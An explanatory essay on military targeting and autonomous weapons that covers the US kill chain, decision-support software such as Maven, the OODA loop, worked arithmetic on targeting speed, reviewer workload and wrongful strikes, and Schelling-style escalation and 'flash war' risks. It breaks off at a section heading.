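# Autonomous strike capability, the speed of targeting, and the risks of faster decisions

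## How a strike is decided, and what autonomy changes

Armed forces use drones, targeting software and autonomous weapons to strike places where they have no troops, and to do it faster than a staff could by hand. A crew flies an armed drone remotely, sometimes from another continent. Targeting software sorts intelligence and proposes targets, which people then accept or reject. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without further human action. Governments and researchers disagree about whether the added speed and reach win wars, and whether they make mistaken strikes and unwanted escalation more likely.

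Much of that disagreement concerns the steps from noticing a possible target to inspecting the damage. Militaries call this sequence the targeting cycle, or the "kill chain". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the US services, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* give detailed public accounts of the US process. The finer procedures are not public; ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the services' shared handbook for short-notice strikes, has restricted distribution.

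### From first sighting to damage assessment

The cycle has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose US forces are hunting a truck that carries and launches ballistic missiles. They know the enemy owns such launchers, but they don't know where this one is, and it moves.

**Find.** An analyst watching video from a surveillance aircraft notices a long vehicle under trees beside a road. The aircraft is there because a commander has already ranked what to look for and where. At this stage the vehicle is only an "emerging target". Staff can send it into the fast process, pass it to the slower planning process, keep looking, or discard it. If it turns out to be protected, they can enter it on the no-strike list.

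**Fix.** Operators turn more sensors on the vehicle. They need to positively identify it, locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit, and estimate how long the launcher will stay exposed. The air commander may have to decide whether to divert a second surveillance aircraft, but the staff running the day's operations can often make that decision themselves.

In the **track** step, somebody has to keep watching the truck. If it drives into a tunnel and the sensors lose it, the staff go back to the fix step, and possibly to the beginning.

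**Target.** In this confusingly named step, people decide whether and how to attack. Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when US forces may use force). They estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon and an aircraft, and make sure no friendly unit is in the way. Then someone with the authority approves the strike. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements to satisfy.

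**Engage.** The order goes to the crew, who must receive and understand it. Checks on the target's identity continue up to and during the attack, in case something on the ground changes.

In the **assess** step, sensors observe the site again. The first report covers only whether the weapon hit and roughly how much damage it did. Commanders generally don't order a second strike based on this report unless the weapon plainly missed. Later reports cover whether the launcher still works, whether the weapon performed as predicted, and what else it damaged.

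Who decides on a strike depends on the target. The joint force commander, who commands all the services in the operation, sets the priorities and is the only one who may designate a "time-sensitive target", one important enough to pull aircraft off other tasks and to justify accepting more risk. For a mission planned in advance, authority to engage normally passes to the crew flying it. For a launcher found after take-off, the U.S. Air Force wants the authority to go to whichever headquarters or control cell has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. The crew may still need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. If the likely civilian harm or political fallout exceeds set thresholds, the decision belongs to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

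### Planned strikes and short-notice strikes

The launcher is a case of dynamic targeting, which covers targets that appear, or that staff confirm, too late for the planned cycle. Deliberate targeting covers strikes planned in advance against targets already on a list. The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles, as people often do. A fixed building can become urgent overnight, and staff can plan an "on-call" attack days ahead, then wait for, say, a particular person to arrive at a house they are watching.

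The US planning cycle for deliberate air strikes takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for a Georgetown University research centre, set out its stages, some of which overlap:

| Hours before the flying day | What the staff do | What they produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's aims into guidance | Air operations directive |
| 60 to 36 | Develop, nominate and rank targets | Prioritised target list |
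| 48 to 18 | Match weapons and aircraft to targets, then schedule them | Master air attack plan |
| 18 to 12 | Write detailed orders, down to refuelling and radio frequencies | Air tasking order |

Units plan their own missions in the hours that remain. Each order covers one day of flying, so about five are usually in progress at once, from one that planners are still developing to one whose results analysts are assessing.

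The process takes three days because each choice constrains the next. Planners match a target to a weapon that will have the right effect on it, and the weapon to an aircraft that can get it past the air defences. The aircraft needs a crew, tankers to refuel it, and perhaps an escort and electronic jamming. The best match for one target often uses up what another needs, so planners have to revise earlier choices. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, staffs have recently done most of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and the versions at different headquarters stop matching. Other causes are physical. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) lists the time that ground crews need to prepare aircraft and that aircrews need to plan a mission and fly in from distant bases. Better software could shorten the clerical part of the 72 hours, but not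 the flying time.

Aircraft can hit a dynamic target within minutes of the information arriving, so the U.S. Air Force describes the belief that every target waits three days as a misperception. But commanders hold back only a small number of aircraft for such work. If a commander suddenly wants several dozen listed targets hit within 24 to 48 hours, there are too many for the dynamic process and it is too late to swap them into the deliberate one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that this repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which one of them saw at first hand. That is a single recollection, but the bottleneck also follows from the timetable.

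### What US doctrine asks for before approval

Someone has to verify a proposed target, which means establishing that it is what it is said to be, that this is still true, and that US forces may lawfully strike it. *Joint Publication 3-60* spreads these three checks over several procedures.

The first procedure is positive identification, which happens at the fix step. Staff identify the target from its appearance, its electronic emissions, and its reply (or silence) when a friendly system queries it. Validation follows at the target step, when operations staff confirm that striking the target serves the commander's objectives, complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and doesn't violate any special restriction. Intelligence agencies may also "vet" a target that carries a high risk of misidentification, but this is optional, and their doubts don't bind the commander.

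Trained and certified staff then estimate collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and civilian property. The estimate informs a legal judgement about proportionality, which requires that the expected harm not be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a commander to authorise a strike, or refer it to a superior, on casualty numbers alone.

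A military lawyer must be immediately available, and commanders "should" consult one at every level, but the published doctrine does not require a lawyer's separate approval for every strike. It does require attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. A school can become a military objective when enemy soldiers occupy it and may stop being one when they leave, so an identification that was correct when it was made can go out of date.

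The same general standards apply to deliberate and dynamic strikes, but because time is short, staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ask commanders to automate the steps of the cycle where possible, but warn about data that quickly goes out of date, such as weather forecasts. If one computer passes a forecast directly to another, the person who receives it may make a risky decision using expired information, without knowing whether a forecaster reviewed it. The same risk applies to data on a truck's location.

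### What troops on the ground used to supply

Much of this information once came from special forces or infantry who spotted the target from nearby. They could tell a fighter from a farmer at a distance where a camera might not, and a controller among them could clear the aircraft to attack or mark the aim point with a laser. After the strike, someone could inspect the site on foot.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff include a case from the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan that shows how many steps a strike could involve. Beforehand, US forces used informants, intercepted signals and imagery to establish the target's habits. Teams that worked with civilians broadcast radio warnings to avoid the area. Others distributed posters and met local leaders, and special forces deployed to reduce the danger to the population. On the night of 16 September 2003, an AC-130 gunship identified the target outside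 a remote village, received clearance and fired. US forces counted eight enemy dead. Teams then brought aid and medical help, and informants reported that the surviving fighters had orders to move in groups of two to five.

The story comes from an article by five US soldiers in an artillery magazine, so its claim of success deserves some caution. It is still useful for showing what people on the ground contributed. Besides observing, they supplied local knowledge, warned civilians and checked the result.

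Staffs far from the theatre were already doing much of this work before the current AI systems arrived. Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded the US air component in the opening phase of the 2011 Libya campaign, said in remarks reprinted by the U.S. Air Force that one targeting centre outside the theatre had developed about 75 percent of her targets. It also did roughly three-quarters of the collateral damage work and virtually all the damage assessment. Imagery can support all of these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of who was inside a building when the roof collapsed.

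### Three kinds of system

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about "military AI" go wrong because an objection to one type of system often doesn't hold for another. Three types matter for the speed of strikes, and they act on different steps.

A remotely piloted aircraft keeps its crew out of danger, but people still watch the video, identify the target and release the weapon. Strikes are faster because the same aircraft carries both the camera and the missile. Find and fix can happen almost together, and approval can take less coordination, because nobody has to summon a second aircraft and describe the target to its crew. In principle, one such aircraft can carry out every step from find to assess.

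Decision-support systems gather data and propose targets or courses of action. They mainly speed up the find, fix and target steps. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026) that his command collected far more information than its analysts could process, and much of it went unused. Software can process that backlog, rank threats, suggest which unit should fire and fill in the order. The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. One Army corps credits it with letting 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000. Once a person approves, Maven sends target data and fire orders directly to artillery units. A person still makes the decision, but now starts from a shortlist generated by software.

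With an autonomous weapon, no person decides on the individual strike. The landmine is a crude example. Once laid, it can't tell friend from foe and is difficult to recall, as retired Air Force officer Dean Korsak told Task & Purpose. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s were far more discriminating, and could engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves once operators switched on automatic mode. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles don't meet the definition because people chose the target before launch, though the missiles steered themselves by comparing the terrain below with stored maps. Wood and colleagues also describe "last-mile" targeting, in which a weapon completes its attack after losing contact with its operator. This counts as autonomous unless the operator had already picked the object it hits.

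A person still decides when and where to activate an autonomous weapon, but the timing of verification changes. That person has to judge in advance what the weapon will encounter over the next minutes or hours, and rely on its sensors for the rest.

A person is *in the loop* if the system can't strike until they approve that particular strike, and *on the loop* if the system goes ahead unless they veto it. If time runs out before the operator acts, a weapon with a person on the loop fires, while one with a person in the loop doesn't. Neither term covers how carefully the person reviews the strike. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", which is broader than whether someone pressed a button.

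### Operators, commanders and escalation

Deptula's phrase covers two jobs. At the operator level, a person checks, for example, whether a truck is a launcher and whether a family is standing next to it. At the command level, someone decides whether to use force at all, against which kinds of target, with how much risk to civilians, and who may approve a strike without further permission. Software that helps with the first job may do little for the second. An operator's mistake can lead to a strike on the wrong target, but a commander's decision can start a wider war even when the target was identified correctly.

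*Tempo* is the rate at which a force completes decisions and actions compared with its opponent, which is different from the speed of any one step. Suppose software cuts the time needed to identify the launcher from twenty minutes to one, but the nearest armed aircraft is forty minutes away and the launcher drives off after thirty. The aircraft still arrives too late.

*Accidental escalation* follows from an act that nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken strike. In 1999 NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. If China had responded with force, that would have been accidental escalation. *Inadvertent escalation* follows from a deliberate act that the attacker did not expect the other side to see as escalatory. For example, a crew might hit the launcher it meant to hit, believing it to be part of a conventional battle, when the enemy also relies on launchers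 of that type for its nuclear missiles. The enemy's leaders may conclude that an attack on their deterrent has begun. Better identification of the launcher would reduce the risk of an accident, but it would not warn the commander how the enemy would interpret the strike.

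## Whether faster decisions give a strategic advantage: the theory

The belief that a faster tempo wins wars owes much to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who in retirement developed an idea about dogfights into a general theory of conflict. He presented the theory in long briefings, which he kept revising, and never wrote a book. After his death, the US Air Force's university press published the 1987 version of the briefings as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

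### Boyd's decision loop

Boyd started with fighter aircraft. He wanted one that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent, because a pilot who switches abruptly between manoeuvres can make a pursuer overshoot. He then extended the idea to combatants in general. A combatant observes what is happening, orients (works out what it means, drawing on experience, training and culture), decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Soldiers call this the OODA loop, after the initials. Boyd argued that a force should run through it at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better, get "inside" the opponent's loop.

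Suppose one side needs ten minutes per cycle and the other needs thirty. The slower side looks at the battlefield at noon and acts at 12:30. The faster side acts at 12:10 and 12:20, so the slower side is responding to a situation that has since changed.

On these numbers alone, the slower side is always half an hour out of date but doesn't fall further behind. Boyd's theory needs a further, psychological step, in which the slower side's picture of events stops matching what it sees. Its commanders become confused, overreact to some things and miss others, and their next cycle takes longer. According to the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, quoted by Kratman in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, the faster side then gains "an advantage that increases with each cycle". The theory depends on this compounding, which happens only if the enemy becomes disoriented. Boyd's examples include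 the German blitzkrieg of 1940 and an Israeli raid of 1976, but he picked these successes to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it.

Boyd's theory was also about more than speed. According to HCSS (2025), a Dutch strategic studies centre, he thought the real advantage came from disrupting how the enemy makes sense of events. Grant Hammond, who edited the briefings, writes that Boyd valued knowing when to slow down. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, gives the example of insurgents, who can operate more slowly than a regular army yet keep the initiative and win by outlasting it.

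### From Boyd to "decision advantage"

US military writers now call the goal "decision advantage". Watson makes a full case for it in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, a chapter from a US defence department institute, arguing that a force's killing power used to depend mainly on its weapons and now depends increasingly on how quickly it can combine sensor data, rank targets and coordinate its units. When a targeting cycle shrinks from hours to minutes, the enemy has less time to move, hide or regroup, and so has fewer safe places, even though the missiles may be no more destructive than before. Constant tracking can also restrict what an enemy does when nobody is shooting.

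Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran in 2026, made the claim more briefly when he said that AI tools help leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Watson is more careful, and wants a force that can deliberately regulate its tempo as well as raise it.

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that Boyd's loop is the right model. The idea of "outpacing" the enemy's loop assumes that the enemy thinks as we do and has similar information. A force that rushes through its own loop can also act before the best moment. Boyd's original case was one pilot against another, whereas an army has many people who work at different paces and depend on each other's information. A mistake at the observation stage can therefore spread a long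 way before anyone catches it.

Speed can also damage a force's own orientation. Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026) describes a unit whose first strikes succeed. The software finds patterns and the analysts confirm them, and the faster this cycle runs, the greater the risk that the unit acts on an outdated picture. This is a hypothesis, but it follows from Boyd's account. If the enemy changes its habits after the first week, the unit can complete its loop very quickly and still be reacting to the old ones.

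### Why a step 60 times faster doesn't make a strike 60 times faster

A hypothetical strike takes ten hours: six to find the target, two to verify it, one to get approval and one for the weapon to fly there. If software cuts the search from six hours to six minutes, that step is 60 times faster. The whole strike still takes 4.1 hours, so it is only about 2.4 times faster.

Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 60. The whole process can't become more than 2.5 times faster, however large *s* gets, because the other steps still take four hours.

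| Change to the ten-hour strike | Total time | Times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding takes 6 minutes | 4.1 hours | 2.4 |
| Finding takes no time at all | 4 hours | 2.5 |
| Finding takes 6 minutes, verification 1 hour | 3.1 hours | 3.2 |
| Finding, verification and approval take 6 minutes each | 1.3 hours | 7.7 |

Once finding targets is fast, verification takes almost half of the remaining time. A commander who wants to go faster will next try to shorten verification or approval, since flight time depends on where the launchers and aircraft are.

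Real staffs overlap some of these steps, so the sum is only a rough guide, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect something similar in air planning. They think software could match aircraft to targets in minutes, but people would still have to review and revise the result, so this stage might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. They conclude that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the armed forces also change who decides, who validates and who oversees.

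How much faster verification and approval can get depends on how much of the work people must do. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* recommends that AI assist with, but not replace, the checks on rules of engagement, proportionality and military necessity. If armies follow that advice, targeting can't take less time than people need to read and think.

Autonomous weapons avoid this floor. White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that at extreme speeds the "decide" step becomes the bottleneck, and that armed forces are replacing Boyd's loop with "predict-act". The system predicts what is about to happen, attaches a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a preset threshold. Air defences such as Iron Dome already fire at incoming missiles this way. People decide only once, when they set the threshold. This saves the hours shown in the middle rows of the table,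 but it also removes the chance for someone to notice that a particular target is odd. White also warns that an enemy could feed the sensors false signals to provoke a predictable response.

### How many reviewers a fast campaign needs

A force can review a high volume of targets without rushing if it has enough reviewers. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and each takes a reviewer 30 minutes. That is 500 hours of work a day, which requires about 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, plus some spare for illness and busy periods. A large military can easily find that many people, though training them takes longer.

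At 1,000 targets an hour, the same standard requires 500 people on duty at any time, or 1,500 across three shifts. If the force keeps its original 21 on duty, each target gets about 75 seconds of staff time.

The first of these rates is plausible. Invezz's *Is AI speeding up war* (2026) put the US campaign against Iran at 2,000 targets in four days, or 500 a day. If 20 people with Maven can replace 2,000, as claimed, the effect on civilians depends on what the other 1,980 did. Civilians lose no protection if those people only copied coordinates between spreadsheets, but they do if some of them checked targets. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts can supply 160 hours of work a day, enough for 320 half-hour reviews if they do nothing else, which is fewer than the 500 targets.

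Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to cut both people and time as one of the main risks of these systems. Leaders see how quickly the software moves information and may underestimate how long the remaining judgements take. They also point out that staff planning ammunition can use the time they save to review plans and explore alternatives. Targeting staff have the same choice, but the defence researcher Noah Sylvia said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster pace put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

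Approval is harder to expand than review. A single commander who had to approve 1,000 strikes a day would have about 86 seconds for each, even working 24 hours a day. Hiring more staff wouldn't help, because only the commander can approve strikes. The force has to delegate approval to lower-ranking people, approve strikes in batches, or strike less often.

### Expected mistakes

The number of wrongful strikes to expect is a product of three things:

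expected wrongful strikes = targets × share wrongly proposed × share of those that review misses

A target is "wrongly proposed" if the software or the analyst misidentified it, or if it is not lawful to attack. The formula leaves out civilians who die in strikes on correctly identified targets. The percentages below are invented to show how the terms interact.

| Targets a day | Wrongly proposed | Missed by review | Wrongful strikes a day |
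| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 40% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.2 |

Between the first row and the third, the number of targets rises tenfold and the number of wrongful strikes rises fortyfold, from one every five days to eight a day. The increase in targets accounts for a factor of ten, and weaker review for the remaining factor of four.

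The arithmetic does not require review to get worse. The last two rows show that the higher volume would be offset if proposals had a tenth as many errors, or if reviewers missed a tenth as many. Better proposals are plausible in some cases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a single shared database would keep one headquarters from striking a target that another has moved to the no-strike list. But they also note that image classifiers can be wrong and report high confidence, and a reviewer with 75 seconds may have little other information to judge by.

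A force can also easily overestimate how good its review is. Suppose it tests its reviewers by adding random errors to the target list, and they catch 90 percent. In a real campaign, the errors might come from an old map that the reviewers also use. They would then miss far more than 10 percent, and all miss the same ones, because the errors would match the map they were checking against.

Moving faster after verification helps because checks go out of date. In the ten-hour example, two hours pass between the end of verification and the impact, and people can walk into a building in that time. Faster approval and a shorter flight reduce that gap, but cutting the verification itself does not.

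The effect of speed on errors also depends on whether the faster force strikes more targets or only strikes the same ones sooner. Suppose a fixed list of 10,000 targets includes 200 mistaken ones, and reviewers miss 10 percent of those. At 100 strikes a day, the campaign lasts 100 days and produces 20 wrongful strikes. At 1,000 a day with equally good review, it lasts ten days and still produces 20, but if reviewers miss 40 percent, it produces 80. So for a fixed list, speed adds errors only if it weakens the checking. If commanders respond to the extra capacity by lengthening the list, errors rise even when the checking is as good as before.

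### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

In the calculations so far, judgement by humans is a source of delay. Goldfarb and Lindsay, an economist and a political scientist, argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that machine learning makes human judgement more valuable. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which roughly match Boyd's four steps. *Prediction* means filling in missing information, for example that a shape is probably a launcher. *Judgement* means deciding what matters and how much, for example whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to the family next door. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the demand for the good data and sound judgement that people use with it, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

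People can sometimes make the judgement in advance by specifying exactly which action should follow from each prediction. One decision can then cover thousands of cases, and a machine can carry it out. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to work where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration. In strategy and command, data are sparse and goals are contested, so people keep the advantage. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines have to work together. A clear goal with poor data is the dangerous combination, because the machine can take the specified action against the wrong object, as in Goldfarb and Lindsay's example of a targeting error.

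Goldfarb and Lindsay also make a historical argument. Industrial weapons mechanised action, and digital networks later automated much of the observing. Each time, the strain moved to another part of the decision loop, and armies often needed more people there. Precision weapons, for instance, let smaller forces do more damage but required more complex command. If the pattern holds, AI will shift more value judgements to junior staff, who will need to understand the politics of a strike as well as the software that proposed it. They warn that when responsibility spreads that widely, it can become unclear who made the decision.

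An opponent facing a force that predicts well has strong reason to use tactics missing from the training data, poison the data, or place its own forces where any strike will be controversial. On this view, wars with AI may therefore become longer and less decisive, contrary to the usual expectation.

The argument is weakest where it draws a clean line between prediction and judgement. A system that ranks targets has to weigh a radar against a bridge, and those weights are value judgements. Watson observes that software increasingly shapes which options appear feasible before a commander starts to choose. Goldfarb and Lindsay could correctly reply that a person still chose the weights, but that person may have been an engineer two years earlier. Judgement can also become more valuable without armed forces providing any more of it. In their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb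 and Lindsay accept that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war. So their theory explains why a force *should* add reviewers when its software gets faster, but it doesn't predict that the force will do so.

### Tactical speed and strategic results

Tactical speed is how fast a force finds and hits targets. A strategic result is the political outcome the war was fought for. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* draws on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, who held that war serves a political object and makes no sense apart from it. Strategy in this tradition connects ends, ways and means. Faster targeting improves one of the ways, but it doesn't provide the end, and it uses up the means more quickly.

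Faster targeting can exhaust a stock of missiles quickly, because software that finds targets does not increase missile production. If each target takes one missile, a stock of 5,000 would last 50 days at 100 targets a day, but only five days at 1,000 a day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the US Army's artillery will quickly run out of ammunition now that Maven has sped up its fire missions, unless resupply speeds up as well.

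As for the ends, a targeting system can't predict whether destroying 1,000 buildings will make a government negotiate, collapse or fight on, even though it can rank those buildings by military value. Just Security describes current US doctrine as aiming only to weaken the enemy and give leaders options, rather than to win wars by bombing alone, as early airmen hoped to do. The enemy also has to agree to stop, and a government that has lost its air defences in four days instead of forty may be no more willing to accept terms.

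Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, reports a diplomat's remark that the United States underestimated Iran's resilience and failed to foresee its countermoves, although AI seemed to help with operations. The remark is a paraphrase of something overheard, so it is weak evidence about Iran, but it illustrates the distinction clearly. Boyd would probably have accepted the distinction, because he wanted to affect how the enemy's leaders perceived events and treated destroying their equipment as one way to do so.

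### The cost of being slow

Those who favour speed can reasonably reply that delay also kills people, because a missile launcher that escapes can fire again at a city or a barracks. According to Invezz, the main reason for compressing the targeting cycle is that launchers and other mobile equipment disappear quickly.

Even a modest gain in speed can decide whether a strike is possible, depending on how long the target is exposed. The 2.4-fold speed-up in the earlier example, which cuts the targeting cycle from ten hours to 4.1, would make it possible to strike a launcher that stays in the open for five hours. It would not help against a launcher that hides again after three hours, and it would be unnecessary against one that stays put for two days. A ship under missile attack may have less time than any human review would take, which is why ships carry automatic defences such as Aegis.

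Slow review also causes deaths that the formula for wrongful strikes leaves out. If reviewers reject or delay a strike on a correctly identified target, and it then kills twenty people, no investigation will list their decision as a targeting error. A fair comparison would count those deaths, along with any that a shorter war would prevent. But both numbers depend on what would have happened otherwise, and commanders who want faster decisions have an incentive to overestimate them.

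The reply also applies to fewer targets than its supporters sometimes imply. It is strongest for incoming missiles, mobile launchers and troops under fire. A headquarters building that has been in the same place for thirty years will still be there after another half-hour of checking, though its contents might not be. If targeting staff know that missiles are leaving its garage tonight, the strike is urgent. Otherwise, the main loss from the extra half-hour is the strike's place in that day's schedule.

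## How speed could cause escalation: the theory

An enemy that sees the other side getting faster will adjust its plans, and some of those adjustments make war more likely. A government may strike first because waiting seems too dangerous. It may also hand decisions to machines in advance because it expects to be too slow to make them itself. Automated forces may then react to each other before anyone can stop them.

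### Striking first for fear of being struck

A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether this kind of fear could push two rational governments into a war that neither wants.

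The argument has two premises: striking first is better than being struck first, and neither side can be sure that the other will hold back. The conclusion is that a government may attack even though it prefers peace. Whether it does depends on the stakes. In his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Let *p* be the chance that the other side attacks when it has no good reason to, through irrationality, error or hidden aims. Then:

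value of waiting = (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 0.5

value of attacking = (1 − *p*) × 0.5

If *p* is 30 percent, waiting is worth 0.55 and attacking 0.35, so a government that prefers peace will wait. Attacking is better only when *p* exceeds 50 percent.

Now suppose the opponent acquires much faster weapons, which could destroy airfields and headquarters before anyone responds. The loss from being struck first is now 2 instead of 0.5. (Schelling's example keeps the gain and the loss equal, but his general formula lets them differ.) If the chance of an attack is still 30 percent, waiting is worth only 0.1, while attacking is still worth 0.35. The threshold for attacking first has dropped from 50 to 20 percent, although the opponent is no more likely to attack than before.

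RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by the defence researcher Burgess Laird, applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons. A state facing them in a crisis would fear a sudden and possibly decisive attack and feel pressure to strike while its forces were intact. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, add that swarms could also make attacking more attractive because they put no crews at risk, may be cheap, and can come from many directions at once, which makes them hard to defend against. In Schelling's terms, this increases both the value of launching a surprise attack and the harm from suffering one.

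Schelling found that between calculating players, fear of the other side's fear does not make matters worse with every round. If both know the basic chance of an unprovoked attack, and it is below the level at which either would attack first, both can see that neither has a reason to shoot, and the suspicion stops growing. If it is above that level for one side, that side attacks, and the other anticipates this and attacks too.

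Governments depend on warning systems that make mistakes. A radar crew can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or dismiss a real attack as a seagull. If the crew requires less evidence before raising the alarm, it will miss fewer real attacks, but its side will launch more often in response to false alarms. A frightened government will accept less evidence, which makes it more dangerous to its opponent and gives the opponent a reason to do the same. Depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other, the risk either settles at a higher level or keeps rising. Faster weapons add to this feedback directly, because a crew with three minutes to decide has seen less data than a crew with thirty.

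Both sides might be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence before acting on a warning, but neither can check the other's standard because it depends on how officers will interpret a warning when it comes. Altmann and Sauer describe a similar obstacle to banning autonomous weapons. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical from outside, and the difference may be a single checkbox in the software.

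Schelling's main remedy was to protect the forces from attack. He develops this idea in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which is excerpted at length in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win…* (2026). A system that can react within fifteen minutes deters an enemy, but it forces an awful choice on its owner whenever the warning is ambiguous. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos can survive an attack, so their owner has time to check the warning. If both sides have such weapons, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." Schelling's historical example was the mobilisation of 1914, when governments rushed their armies to the border by rail and found it dangerous to stop. They hurried because they believed the slower side would lose, and the same pressure can arise without computers.

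### Machines that react to each other

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, he asked whether automated forces could produce a "flash war", in which they escalate a conflict too quickly for people to control.

The argument assumes that both sides have authorised machines to respond, that the machines respond faster than people can intervene, and that each machine reacts to the other side's behaviour. Nobody can test beforehand how the machines will interact, because neither side will share its software with the enemy. Fighting could therefore escalate in a way that neither government chose.

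Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms deployed close together during a severe crisis. The control software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may not survive. One system misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and counter-attacks. The opposing swarm then detects a real attack and responds, and every action after the initial error may be what the programmers intended.

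The number of exchanges before a person can step in is roughly:

exchanges ≈ human intervention time ÷ machine reaction time

Altmann and Sauer put communication delays at up to a few seconds and human deliberation at a few minutes. If intervention takes three minutes in all and each machine reaction takes half a second, the machines react 360 times before anyone stops them.

Whether a large number of exchanges leads to escalation depends on how strong each response is compared with the last. In a series of 360 responses, if each is 2 percent weaker than the one before, the fighting almost stops by the end, but if each is 2 percent stronger, the final response is more than 1,200 times as strong as the first, assuming there is enough ammunition. How strongly the software responds to a small provocation therefore matters as much as how fast it responds.

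Something similar happened in online retail in April 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million, as Altmann and Sauer recount. In a simplified version, one program always charges 30 percent more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1 percent less than the first program. Each rule looks harmless separately, but together they raise prices by about 29 percent each round, so a $50 book passes $23 million after about 52 rounds. One of the sellers eventually noticed, before anyone had bought the book.

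The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share indices and the shares of major companies suddenly collapsed. High-speed trading programs played an essential part. Automatic "circuit breakers" then suspended trading and stopped the fall from spreading. Regulators later added breakers for individual shares, and the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has suggested similar safeguards for military AI.

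The comparison with automated trading holds for how programs can amplify each other's behaviour, but not for how the episode ends. An exchange can halt both the buyer and the seller, and neither loses its position by obeying. It can also cancel some trades afterwards. Two states at war have no such authority above them, and, as Scharre told Rodriguez, there is no good way to call a timeout. Nor can anyone reverse losses such as the sinking of a ship.

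A state can still limit its own machines without the enemy's agreement, for example by making a swarm withdraw after ten shots unless an officer renews its authority. But if the enemy's swarm has no such limit, the swarm that withdraws may lose, and commanders will be tempted to raise or remove the limit. An agreed limit would avoid this if each side could trust the other to keep it.

Machines could also miss the signals that people use to end a fight. In the RAND commentary, Laird considers a commander who reduces operations to show restraint and make room for diplomacy. Enemy systems programmed to exploit every opening might treat the lull as a chance to attack harder. A programmer who foresaw this could add an exception, but an enemy might then exploit it by faking a lull.

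Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to opponents with similar weapons. If only one side has autonomous swarms, the swarms can't enter a feedback loop with an opposing autonomous system. The weaker side may still escalate out of the fear that Schelling described, but people would make that decision.

### Delegating for fear of being too slow

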